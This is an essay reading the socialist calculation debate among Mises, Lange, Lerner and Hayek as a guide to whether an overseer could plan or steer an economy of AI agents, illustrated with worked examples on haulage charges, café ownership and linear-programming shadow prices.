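# Can an Economy of AI Agents Be Steered? The Question Read Through the Socialist Calculation Debate

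## The calculation debate and economies of AI agents

The socialist calculation debate is an argument among economists, going back to 1920, over whether a central authority could run an economy as well as a market does. Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian, opened it by claiming that a state that owned every mine and factory would have no way to work out what to do with them. In the 1930s Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist, and Abba Lerner, of the London School of Economics, explained how public enterprises could run on prices set by a board. Friedrich Hayek answered that markets draw on knowledge that no board could collect.

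Software can now buy, sell, negotiate and plan on behalf of people and firms. If such software comes to make a large share of an economy's transactions, a public authority may want the result to serve a purpose that none of the buyers or sellers is pursuing, such as cleaner air. Whether and how the authority can achieve this depends on many of the points on which Mises, Lange and Hayek disagreed.

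### Capital goods without prices

The problem Mises (1920) set out in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* concerns capital goods, the machines, materials and half-finished products that firms use to make other things. He thought citizens of a socialist state could still trade their rations of consumer goods, such as soft drinks for beer, and use money to do so. If one cigar regularly traded for five cigarettes, the administration would have to respect that rate. But the state would own all the capital goods and never sell them, so no exchange rates between them could form.

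His example is a railway. A new line would make it cheaper to move some goods, but building it would use up labour, iron, coal and machinery. Somebody has to weigh the savings against the costs, and nobody can subtract tons of iron from hours of labour. Market prices express every item as a sum of money, so the comparison becomes arithmetic. Prices also reflect other people's plans, so a builder who cannot cover the price of iron learns that someone else has a better use for it. A state without such prices can still decide whether to build the railway, but only from vague estimates.

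Mises considered two ways around this and rejected both. The first, which many socialists of his day hoped to use, was to count in hours of labour. He imagined two products that each take ten hours in all, one using two units of a scarce raw material and the other using one. Counting hours values them equally, though the first uses twice as much of the material. The second was to let state enterprises charge one another. Mises argued that when a state coal syndicate supplies a state iron syndicate, no real price can form unless each owns its means of production, in which case the system is no longer socialism.

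Mises held that planners could not tell waste from thrift, which is a stronger claim than that they would be wasteful. He allowed one exception. In an economy where nothing ever changed, planners could in principle carry on from the last market prices, but he thought no such economy could exist. He also granted that the administration "may know exactly what goods are most urgently needed", but held that it has no way to value the means of producing them.

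### A board that sets prices by trial and error

Lange thought Mises's challenge useful enough to propose a statue of him for the hall of the future Central Planning Board. The Warsaw economist Jacek Kochanowicz tells this story in a 1990 introduction to Mises's essay, along with the background to Lange's answer. In 1908 the Italian economist Enrico Barone had described a whole economy as a system of equations whose solution would supply the missing prices, but he judged the equations impossible to solve in practice. Lange proposed finding the prices by trial and error instead.

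People in his scheme choose their own jobs and purchases, so, as the essay *Capitalism as socialism* notes, there are genuine markets for labour and for consumer goods. The public owns the capital goods, and no market exists for those. The board announces a price for each. Managers of public enterprises must treat the announced prices as fixed, pick the cheapest way to produce, and order what they need. Suppose the board prices steel at £50 a ton and orders come to 1,200 tons when only 1,000 are available. It raises the price to £55. Managers who can make do with less steel, or with aluminium, now do so, and orders fall to 980 tons. The board trims the price a little and goes on. At no point does it need to know why anyone wanted steel. (Whether such rounds settle down at all is a mathematical question, and a hard one.)

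In the first version of his rules, Lange had managers minimise average cost and had each industry produce the amount at which price equalled that minimum. Lerner (1936), in *A Note on Socialist Economics*, objected that this copies a perfectly competitive market in equilibrium, a state real economies never reach. Under his own rules, every producer must make its product at the least total cost and expand output as long as the price covers marginal cost, meaning the cost of the additional output.

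The difference between Lange's rule and Lerner's matters when, say, a cement works is too large for its market. One more ton costs £6 to make, the average ton costs £10 including the idle kilns, and buyers will pay £8. Under Lange's rule, the industry would cut output until the price rose to £10. Under Lerner's, it would expand output until the price fell to marginal cost, despite the accounting loss, because each extra ton is worth more to its buyer than the resources used to make it. Later accounts of Lange's scheme, including Kochanowicz's, describe its managers as following the marginal-cost rule.

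Lerner found a second error, in how Lange wanted to return the profits of public enterprises to citizens, which was as a percentage on top of their wages. In Lerner's example, two jobs pay £2 and £3 a week because that is what a worker adds to output in each. A dividend of 100 per cent raises the incomes to £4 and £6. The harder job now attracts people who need as much as £2 more to accept the extra hardship, although they add only £1 more to output by taking it. A dividend unrelated to the wage avoids this, because payments that depend on people's choices change those choices, whether or not that was the intention.

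### Knowledge that no one holds as a whole

Hayek's first reply to Lange, in 1940, was largely practical. According to Kochanowicz, he asked what would motivate the managers and pointed out that the state would need a great many controllers to check their calculations. Lange promised an answer for that autumn. Kowalik (1987) writes in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society* that Lange gave it only a quarter of a century later, in the essay "The Computer and the Market". In the meantime, Lange declined to revise his book for a second edition because his views had moved too far from it. Kowalik thinks they had moved toward a mixed economy of public and private firms.

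By then Hayek had shifted the debate to the knowledge problem. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that the facts about resources and wants exist only as fragments, some of them contradictory, in the heads of separate people. If one mind had all these facts, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of logic. Hayek was concerned mainly with knowledge of particular times and places, such as that a machine is standing idle or a cargo ship is about to sail half empty, and less with scientific knowledge, which a panel of experts might assemble. Statistics lose this local knowledge because whoever compiles them must lump together items that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on exactly those differences.

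In Hayek's account, markets get around this problem through prices. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and users of tin economise without having to learn which of the two happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, so the users of those substitutes adjust too. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though hardly any of them know the cause. Hayek claimed only that they move in the right direction, not that they adjust perfectly. He added that even an all-knowing planner would need something like prices, because the planner would have to attach a number to each scarce resource and consult it at every small decision.

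A defender of Lange can partly answer this by pointing out that Lange's managers do use their local knowledge, since the board sets prices and leaves them to run the plants. But the board would still have to keep revising prices for a great many goods in many places, and Hayek saw the economic problem as mainly one of adapting quickly to change.

### AI agents as buyers and sellers

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a person or organisation, for example by buying or negotiating. It is typically a language model connected to tools such as a browser, a payment account or a firm's records.

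An agent economy is a set of markets in which AI agents make many or most of the transactions. In such an economy, software could do the work of the shipper in Hayek's example of the half-empty ship. Suppose a joinery in Leeds has to get six pallets of doors to Bristol by Friday, and the owner tells an AI agent to arrange it for at most £300. The agent sends a request to several hauliers. One haulier's agent finds a lorry in its firm's schedule that will drive south half empty on Thursday. The detour would cost £90, and the agent asks for £240. The joinery's agent offers £150. After two more messages they settle on £180, book the slot and transfer the money. The joinery has paid £120 less than its limit and the haulier has made £90 over its costs, though neither agent told the other its firm's limit or costs.

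The amount of paid work agents can do is growing quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5, a model from the company Anthropic, at 15.8 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for the newer Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

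An agent that can complete a freelance project may still be unable to do an employee's job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The index also doesn't test whether an agent bargains well, so it is better evidence of what agents could sell than of how they would trade.

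Trading through AI agents would be cheap. Anthropic charges $8 for every million tokens (words or pieces of words) that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 for every million it writes. A negotiation in which the agent reads ten thousand tokens and writes two thousand would cost about 16 cents, so it would be worth negotiating over sums too small for a person to bother with.

### Planning and steering

In a planned economy, a centre decides what is produced and who gets it, whereas a centre that steers moves the overall outcome toward a chosen goal while the agents keep making their own decisions. An overseer is a regulator, a central bank, a platform or any public body that tries to steer. A planner of road freight would assign the joinery's pallets to a particular lorry, but an overseer might charge £50 for each lorry that passes through a city with bad air. The two agents would then look for another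 route or a fuller lorry, or pay the charge.

People often confuse steering an economy with planning it, which leads to bad inferences in both directions. The overseer can set its £50 charge without knowing about the doors, so a proof that no centre could schedule every lorry would not show that the charge must fail. Nor would the charge's success in cleaning the air show that the city could run the haulage industry.

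Lange's board falls somewhere between steering and planning. Managers, workers and shoppers decide for themselves, which looks like steering. But the board fixes the rate of investment and the supply of public goods, as a planner would. It also has to find the prices of capital goods itself, because no market sets them, whereas a government that taxes petrol adds to a price that traders have already found.

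An overseer can steer an economy of AI agents in four ways. It can command a quantity, for instance by admitting no more than 2,000 lorries a day to the city. It can change prices through taxes or payments, as the £50 charge does. It can set rules for how agents deal with one another, such as requiring a haulier's agent to disclose whom it works for or forbidding it to swap price plans with a rival's agent. Finally, it can change what the agents pursue, by getting their developers to train or instruct them to weigh pollution along with cost.

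The more commands an authority gives, the closer it comes to central planning. Agents can decide everything else under a cap on lorries, but would have almost nothing left to decide if every good had a quota. AI agents differ most from the traders Hayek described in how easily others can change their aims. A government can tax a merchant but can seldom change the merchant's aims, whereas somebody trains every AI agent and writes its instructions. Lange and Lerner similarly relied on managers to follow a rule even when it required them to keep expanding at a loss. Mises did not believe that salaried managers with no stake in the profits would show the initiative of owners. Whether AI agents reliably pursue what their developers intend is a separate question that experiments can address.

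### What any overseer has to do

Suppose the city chooses cleaner air as its collective goal, meaning an outcome chosen for the whole group, as distinct from what each agent pursues. It must then know facts such as how much harm a lorry does and how many trips could go elsewhere. Hayek's argument is about this kind of knowledge. How much the city needs to know depends on the means it chooses. A flat charge requires far less information than a timetable for every vehicle.

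It must also compute an answer. Lorries that avoid one city drive through the next, which may respond with its own charge, so the right charge for each city comes to depend on the charges in all the others. In Barone's equations, each price likewise depended on all the others.

Then the city has to get the agents to report honestly and act as it intends. If it exempts the firms that the charge would hurt most, every haulier's agent has a reason to exaggerate the harm. If the charge applies only above a certain weight, agents may split their loads among vans just under the limit, and the air may be no cleaner. Lange's proposal has the same problem, because managers were to report their orders and costs to a board that could not easily check them.

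Someone also has to choose the goal. Cleaner air makes doors in Bristol more expensive, and some of the people who breathe the air don't buy the doors. Mises set this problem aside by supposing that a dictator or a majority vote would express the communal will. Lerner gave it more thought for investment. He suggested letting citizens save and borrow at a state bank, within limits, so that the authorities could see how much people wanted to put off consumption and set the rate of investment to match. But he left the authorities free to prefer another criterion, and knowing how much people save does not settle whether their savings should determine the rate.

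Some of the evidence on these four tasks is theoretical and consists of arguments about what a centre can know, theorems about computation and incentives, and work on whose goals an economy serves. The rest comes from simulated economies, experiments with AI agents, the records of planned economies and of markets run by algorithms, and current designs and rules for oversight.

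## Arguments about whether a centre can know enough

Hayek's case against planning concerns three kinds of knowledge: facts about a particular time and place, skills that people cannot put into words, and facts that nobody knows until firms compete. AI has made it much easier for a centre to collect local facts and somewhat easier for it to copy skills. It has helped least with the facts that competition reveals, and much of the current dispute over AI and planning is about how much those facts matter.

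### Local facts

The half-empty lorry that could carry the doors from Leeds is the sort of fact Hayek had in mind. A dispatcher in his day would have kept it in his head, but now it is probably in scheduling software. A centre that could read every haulier's schedule would find the lorry sooner than a broker could. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) discusses Hayek's examples of half-filled journeys and surplus stock. It argues that a shopkeeper used to know such things better than any distant executive, but that machine learning on detailed till records at Walmart's headquarters can reverse that advantage.

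A database can also keep a separate record for every pallet, so Hayek's objection that statistics leave out such detail is much weaker wherever someone keeps those records.

Many of Hayek's local facts are exceptions, such as a broken machine or a flooded road, and these are harder for a centre to know about. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2026) point out that training a statistical model to do well on average makes it more accurate in common situations but less accurate in rare ones, and that the model may give no sign when a situation is rare. They accept that language models can connect the paperwork in a Nebraska field office with statistics from Florida, which large organisations have always found difficult. Officials would then see much more than before, but they would rely on summaries with omissions they could not easily trace.

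Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list rare cases among the limits of AI, but they expect those limits to recede as models learn to generalise from fewer examples. If they are right, the centre's problem with local facts is how many it captures and how accurately, and that problem will keep shrinking.

### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager whose client asks for more time to repay a loan. The client's posture, the rhythm of his speech and small differences from their past meetings make her uneasy. She could not write out these cues for a planning board, just as a pianist could not state the angle of each finger.

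A planner who has to ask people what they know cannot collect skills they are unable to describe. A machine learning model can learn such skills from recordings of skilled people at work, without anyone describing them. Software now drives cars, for example, though Polanyi thought that no schooling in theory could replace a driver's skill. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that AI systems have learned the working habits of expert staff from transcripts.

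The Cosmos Institute essay answers that driving means responding to physical surroundings, whereas the bank manager interprets a person, has her own reputation at stake and changes the conversation by what she asks. It treats this as a difference in kind. That is weak as a prediction about what AI can learn, because driving was once a standard example of a skill that machines could not acquire. The essay's argument about data is stronger. Someone chooses to store the transcript, the accounts and the outcome of the loan, but not the handshake or the pauses, and the model learns only from what they stored.

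Even a perfect copy of a branch manager's skill at judging loans would have to be in the meeting with the applicant to pick up the cues. A bank could put a copy in every branch, but it would then have to decide whether the copy or head office should rule on each loan.

### Facts that only competition brings out

Hayek went further in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002). He treated competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise stay unknown or go unused. A haulier who has always charged £240 for a trip may look for a cheaper way to run it only when a rival offers £200. Until then, a planner with all the haulier's records would not find the lower cost in them, because the haulier does not know it either.

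New products are the usual example. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record, and the rest of the company objected to making one, but co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. The Dutch pension investor APG makes the same point in *AI and the upside-down world* (APG, 2026) about the iPhone, which consumers were not asking for in 2006.

A planner could run trials too, and AI could make many of them cheaper. But APG asks who would choose which ideas to test and which failures deserve a second chance. A central planner would have to apply one judgement to all these choices, whereas in a market millions of firms, investors and consumers make them separately, and losses end most of the bad ones.

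The Walkman is a less clear example than it looks, though, because Morita was at the centre of a large organisation and rightly overruled both the surveys and opinion within the company. The market mattered because Sony could try the idea at its own expense, without anyone else's permission.

A planner might use AI to predict how the trials would turn out instead of running them. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a 2026 preprint, argues that models trained on market data learn the patterns of past trade but not opportunity costs, meaning what each resource would be worth in its best alternative use. It claims that only competitive bidding reveals these costs. That may be too strong, since a planner can calculate opportunity costs among the uses it already knows about, though it cannot account for uses that nobody has thought of yet.

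### A headquarters and two managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig built a mathematical model of when control should move to the centre. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the income they earn.

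They split it according to the Shapley value, a formula that pays each party the average of what it adds, taken over all the orders in which the parties could join the group. Three parties can join in six orders. In three of these, a given manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she can produce alone. In one, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the other two, she joins last. Because each party receives only part of what its effort yields, all of them tend to make too little effort. The better form of ownership is the one that gives them stronger reasons to make more.

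Which form that is depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is an effort's yield when both cafés are available to work together, divided by its yield when only one is. Local autonomy, α, is what a manager could get alone with her own café, as a share of the yield from working with headquarters. It runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose some extra effort by a manager yields £60 when she works with headquarters and only her own café is involved. Local autonomy is 0.2, so alone she would get £12 from it. If she owns the café, she receives a sixth of the £60 and half of the £12, which makes £16. If headquarters owns both cafés, she can produce nothing alone, but headquarters brings both cafés to its dealings with her, so she receives a sixth of £60 times the multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 gives her £15, and a multiplier of 2 gives her £20. (She also receives a share of what the full group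 produces, but that is the same in both cases.)

The break-even multiplier here is 1.6. In general, central ownership gives the managers stronger incentives when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is always better above this threshold. It can also be better below the threshold if headquarters' effort is valuable enough.

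The knowledge problem arises when each café is useless without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood and she cannot pass that knowledge on. Headquarters may own both cafés, but when it deals with one manager, the other café is of no use to either of them, so the multiplier no longer applies. She receives £10 under central ownership and £16 if she owns the café, while headquarters has the same incentives either way. Local ownership is therefore better however much the cafés would gain from coordination, which is Hayek's conclusion in the terms of the model.

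If AI can record the manager's knowledge and pass it on, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge. The multiplier and the condition λ > 1 + 3α then apply again. This makes central control possible, but whether it is worthwhile still depends on how much there is to coordinate. Two cafés that share only a logo, for example, have little to coordinate and might have a multiplier of 1.1.

Headquarters may also have too much to attend to. In a version of the model with N similar managers, of whom headquarters can handle K, the multiplier λ must exceed (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With 100 cafés and local autonomy (α) of 0.2, as before, λ must exceed about 12 if headquarters can handle only ten cafés, but about 1.2 if AI lets it handle all 100.

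The model is about ownership and effort, so it only loosely fits the argument it is meant to update. Hayek worried that a centre would make bad decisions because it lacked the facts. In the model, all three parties work together under either form of ownership, so their knowledge gets used, and ownership affects only how hard they try. The model also includes no rival café whose success might teach the chain something. And the chain operates within a market, where it can buy flour at a price that traders have already found. The model therefore gives a reason to expect larger, more centralised firms, but a planned economy would have to do without the market prices those firms rely on.

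Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions would stay local even if AI made all of them. Signals take time to travel, which is why some trading firms put their computers next to the exchange, and machines, like people, cannot foresee every contingency. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

### Evidence from American firms

The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. US retailing fits these predictions well. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies set when each shop should mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest retailers' share of sales has risen from less than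 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today. The share of retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017.

Across the American private sector, the top four firms' share of an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest more in information technology also grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

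Nearly all of this evidence predates firms' use of language models, so it is about databases and networks. Market share is also a poor measure of who makes decisions, since a merger can raise it without moving any knowledge to headquarters. The histories of Walmart and Mrs. Fields are more relevant because they show decisions being moved out of shops, but they cover only two companies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

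In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the Toronto economist Avi Goldfarb argues that AI could equally move control outward. He notes that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions follow a manual. With powerful AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well at an innovation challenge as teams without it. He adds that generative AI has spread quickly, with 40 per cent of American adults under 65 using it by late 2024.

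Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that their argument can also favour decentralisation if headquarters' knowledge becomes transferable, but they think the centre keeps its advantage where coordination matters greatly. Goldfarb replies, in effect, that coordination does not require ownership. Shopify, for example, gives small sellers shared tools for payments and logistics and leaves the business decisions to them. He is also sceptical of drawing conclusions about socialism from a model of firms, though he leaves that question to others.

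### The dispute over AI and planning

In August 2026, Martin Sandbu, a commentator at the Financial Times, argued that AI could serve a socialist planned economy of a kind that was "never remotely realistic" before, according to the extract in INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026). He suggests going beyond Lange's search for the right prices by having AI predict who wants, needs or can produce what, and at what cost, "better than market prices could ever summarise".

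That phrase comes from *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a hostile reply by the economist Craig Pirrong on his blog, Streetwise Professor. Pirrong allows that AI might predict which car he would buy, but he doubts that it could work out how he weighs leisure against income, which may change from day to day. Production also changes as machines break and workers find better ways to use them, while an AI system is trained only on the past. Firms already struggle to learn what their own employees know, so he sees no reason why a planner would find it easy.

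The point about training no longer applies to systems that can look things up, since an AI agent can read this morning's breakdown report. Pirrong's objection is better. Sandbu's planner would learn about wants and costs from the prices of many transactions, but those transactions would stop once AI allocated the resources. However capable the model, it would then be relying on information that nobody was updating. That could work only in an unchanging economy, the case for which Mises made an exception.

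Pirrong's own example of electricity shows that a centre can do much of the allocating if participants keep sending it offers. Regional operators in the United States collect offers to supply power and bids to buy it, for periods as short as five minutes, and compute which plants should run. He compares this to the market socialism of Lange and Lerner. Because each power station's owner states a price, the operator does not have to predict what the owner will accept.

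Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that computation cannot replace competitive discovery, which is the Austrian position in its general form. They describe the economic problem as sorting out which of the technically feasible ways to make things are worth using. Dapprich and Greenwood (2024), in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, answer that planning by computer can do this sorting. The planner does not need to know the best methods beforehand, because it can list many feasible ones and calculate which combination best meets its targets with the resources available.

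The calculation also yields a shadow price for each scarce resource, which is how much the planner's objective would rise if one more unit were available. Suppose the plan includes oak and pine doors, and oak has a high shadow price. A joiner who sees this price learns that saving oak is worth some trouble, and can use her own knowledge to find a way without explaining it to the board. Dapprich and Greenwood think shadow prices could in this way do for producers what Mises said market prices do.

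For consumer goods, they describe a system in which people pay with tokens. If shoppers want more apples than there are, the token price rises. If that price is high relative to the cost of growing apples, the planners raise the target for apples. The planners can thus respond to shoppers' tastes without anyone having to describe them.

This answers the charge that planners must assume they already know how to produce efficiently. It is a weaker answer to the problem of discovery, because the joiner's new method can enter the plan only after she has found it, and Dapprich and Greenwood leave open what would motivate her to look. They also admit that their plans cover whole sectors rather than particular firms and places, and that the token system assumes near-future demand will resemble current demand. The more their scheme relies on people like the joiner acting on shadow prices, the closer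 it comes to Lange's. Both sides then want producers to use their own judgement, but disagree about whether useful prices can exist without private owners who trade.

Lynne Kiesling objects to treating economic knowledge as data. In Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, she describes data as what is left behind when people perceive, judge and act. What something costs depends on what people would have to give up for it, and a machine has no preferences of its own with which to value that. She concludes that AI cannot do economic calculation without human input. This is a stronger objection to a central planner than to an economy of AI agents, in which each agent has an owner who can supply the preferences.

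Daron Acemoglu (2023) argues in Project Syndicate that "AI socialism" poses only a superficial challenge to Hayek. In his view, it overlooks the creation of new information and would concentrate power dangerously even if all the computations worked. He sees a deeper challenge in the market itself, where the companies developing AI are gathering vast amounts of information. People have long used Hayek's argument to oppose regulation, but Acemoglu suggests that keeping the use of information decentralised may now require it.

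### What a centre can learn about AI agents

When AI agents do the trading, part of the know-how that Polanyi described is no longer in anyone's head. An agent's skill is largely in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A lender might need recordings of thousands of meetings to imitate the bank manager, but whoever holds an agent's weights can transfer its skill by copying a file. A firm can also log every message its agent sends and every record it consults.

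An overseer with such a copy could run tests that are impossible with a human dispatcher. It could give a haulier's agent the same job a thousand times, varying the city charge from £10 to £100, and count how often the agent picks another route. In the café model, this knowledge can pass to headquarters from the start.

However, an overseer that has an agent's weights may still not understand them. Farrell and Shalizi note that researchers often cannot tell how a language model represents what it has learned, and that some of its internal categories may match no human concept. The thousand tests would show the overseer what the agent did in them, but not directly what it would do on a job unlike any of them.

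Much of the relevant information is outside a model's weights. Hundreds of hauliers may use the same model with different instructions, customers and daily schedules. Testing a copy of one haulier's agent without its schedule would not reveal that a lorry is half empty. Firms can also rewrite their instructions overnight, and developers keep releasing new models, so a test in March may be a poor guide to how agents behave in May. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig raise the possibility that machines will create more contingencies for other machines to consider.

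The owners also have reasons to withhold data. The joinery got a good price because its agent never revealed the most the joinery would pay. If the logs went to an overseer and then leaked, every haulier would know what to ask for next time. People who cannot withhold information may distort it. Farrell and Shalizi describe how provincial officials in China learned to manipulate statistics when the country's leaders rewarded them for economic growth. They expect the same contest to continue if leaders rely on reports generated by language models, because subordinates can shape the documents the models use. Whether a centre can use the information AI agents hold therefore depends heavily on who has a legal right to the records and who can check them.

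Copying could also weaken discovery. Acemoglu imagines a large share of humanity getting its information from the same model. If most hauliers used one model, their agents might all consider the same few routes, and fewer would find a better one. If this conjecture is right, the agents that are easiest for an overseer to study may not be the ones that serve the economy best.

### What a planner and an overseer need to know

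Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, suggests that neither Mises nor Hayek gave a conclusive argument that central planning is impossible in principle. The recent dispute supports this view. With AI, a planner could gather a great many recorded facts, copy many skills and supply familiar goods, much as Walmart stocks its own shelves. But if it ended competition, it could not learn what competition would have shown, and its information about costs and tastes would become more outdated every year. It could slow this by letting rival producers experiment at their own risk, but the plan would then cover fewer decisions.

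Steering requires less knowledge, partly because the city can correct its £50 charge over time. It has to measure air pollution, and if the air is still bad after a few months, it can raise the charge to £60. This is Lange's trial and error applied to one price, while traders find all the others. Pirrong's best objection does not apply, because the transactions continue. The charge also gives hauliers a reason to find cleaner ways of working that the city has not thought of.

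Other ways of steering require different knowledge. To cap traffic at 2,000 lorries a day, the city has to know how much traffic it can allow before the air becomes too polluted. Unless it sells the 2,000 places, it doesn't learn what the excluded trips were worth. A developer who trains agents to weigh pollution against cost has to anticipate the situations they will meet, or trust them in unusual ones, where statistical models tend to do worst.

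Clean air is also a fairly easy goal, since instruments can measure it. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, argues that knowledge about ethical harm in software firms is as scattered as the knowledge Hayek described, and that no price aggregates it. One of his examples is a system that keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it. The developer knows this but sees it as a technical trade-off. The managers know who the users are and how exposure might hurt them, but not that the data is still there. An overseer that wanted AI agents to respect privacy would have to combine these two pieces of knowledge before deciding what to charge for or forbid.

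## Theorems about computing and communicating a plan

Hayek granted that a mind holding every relevant fact would face only a problem of logic. But for an economy with millions of goods, solving that problem might take longer than the period the plan covers. Gathering the facts might also require too many messages. Economists and computer scientists have proved theorems about both the computation and the communication required, and several apply to markets as much as to planners.

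### A plan for doors and windows

Suppose a planner runs a workshop that makes doors and windows, and values a batch of doors at 3 and a batch of windows at 4. A batch of either takes one unit of labour, but doors take one unit of electricity and windows take three. The workshop has four units of labour and six of electricity. If it makes x batches of doors and y of windows, the planner has to

maximise 3x + 4y, subject to x + y ≤ 4 (labour) and x + 3y ≤ 6 (electricity),

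with neither x nor y below zero.

This is a linear program, meaning that the objective and all the limits are sums of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. If such a problem has a best plan, there is one at a corner, where limits meet, so the planner only has to compare four plans here. Making nothing is worth 0, making only windows (x = 0, y = 2) is worth 8, and making only doors (x = 4, y = 0) is worth 12. The fourth plan (x = 3, y = 1) uses up both the labour and the electricity, and is the best, worth 13.

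With a fifth unit of labour, the best plan would be 4.5 batches of doors and half a batch of windows, worth 15.5. The shadow price of labour is therefore 2.5. A seventh unit of electricity would raise the value only to 13.5, so its shadow price is 0.5. A unit of labour in this workshop is thus worth five units of electricity, although nobody has ever traded either. This is the kind of comparison Mises had in mind when he complained that nobody can subtract tons of iron from hours of labour.

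At these prices, the inputs for a batch of doors cost 2.5 + 0.5 = 3, and those for a batch of windows cost 2.5 + 1.5 = 4. Both goods break even. Suppose a joiner suggests making shutters, worth 5 a batch, from two units of labour and one of electricity. The inputs would cost 5.5, so the planner should turn her down. If she finds a way to make them with one and a half units of labour, the inputs would cost 4.25 and the plan should change.

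*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) reviews the general theorem, which goes back to the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, and applies it to an economy in which machines do all the work. The objective is consumption, with each good weighted by what people pay for it. A plan is locally optimal, meaning that no small change can improve it, if and only if there are shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit. McAllester concludes that central optimisation of this kind is essentially equivalent to a free market of agents pursuing profit.

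The two are equivalent only once they have reached the best plan. Suppose the planner announces prices of 2.5 and 0.5 and lets the producers choose quantities. They break even on doors and windows at any scale, so they have no reason to prefer three batches of doors to four. Four batches of doors and no windows would leave two units of electricity idle and be worth only 12. Someone has to notice the idle electricity, or the planner has to send quantities along with the prices. When each extra batch costs more than the last, a price fixes the quantity, because the producer stops where the next batch would make a loss. McAllester also notes that an economy would have to approach the optimum in steps, measuring consumer prices again at each one.

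### Calculation without money

Kantorovich developed his method in 1939 while working on problems from the plywood industry. Cockshott's *Mises, Kantorovich and Socialist Economic Calculation* retells his first example. A factory has three milling machines, three turret lathes and one automatic lathe, and needs equal numbers of two parts, A and B. If each machine makes equal numbers of both, the factory produces 77 pairs an hour. Kantorovich instead gave each machine the part at which it was relatively best. The automatic lathe can make 80 Bs an hour but only 30 As, so it makes only Bs. The turret lathes make 60 As, and the milling machines make 26 As and 6 Bs to equalise the totals. Output rises to 86 pairs an hour, an increase of about 12 per cent.

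Cockshott presents this as an answer to Mises, because the calculation starts from physical quantities and maximises how far the factory meets its target. It is a good answer at the scale of a factory, but the target was easy to choose, since an A is no use without a B. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, a 2012 essay by Cosma Shalizi, points out that the planners of a whole country would have to supply values that the mathematics cannot, either by deciding how many towels a nappy is worth or by fixing the proportions of everything by decree.

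A planner's problem is easier if each product has only one recipe, because there are no methods to choose between. The planner must work out how much of each product to make so that the right amounts remain for consumers after industries have taken what they need from one another. The economist Wassily Leontief wrote this as x = Ax + d, where x lists the total output of each product, d lists what consumers are to receive, and the table A shows how much of each product goes into a unit of every other. The solution is x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix, a table that works like the number 1 in multiplication.

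Suppose a unit of steel takes half a unit of electricity, a unit of electricity takes a fifth of a unit of steel, and consumers are to get 40 units of electricity and 100 of steel. The planner can start from those amounts, work out what making them would use up, add that to what consumers are to get, and repeat with the new totals. The totals go from 40 and 100 to 90 and 108, then to 94 and 118, and settle at 100 and 120.

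Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, builds on this method and notes that the basic equations leave out time, so the steel has to be ready in the same period as the electricity used to make it. The equations also contain only one recipe for each product, so they can't be used to check whether a recipe that saves electricity would be better.

### The dispute over size

In "The Computer and the Market" (1967), Lange wrote that his answer to Hayek had become much simpler because planners could now put the equations on an electronic computer and get the solution in less than a second. He described the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". But he acknowledged that some economies might be too complex for any computer, in which case planners would have to keep using markets.

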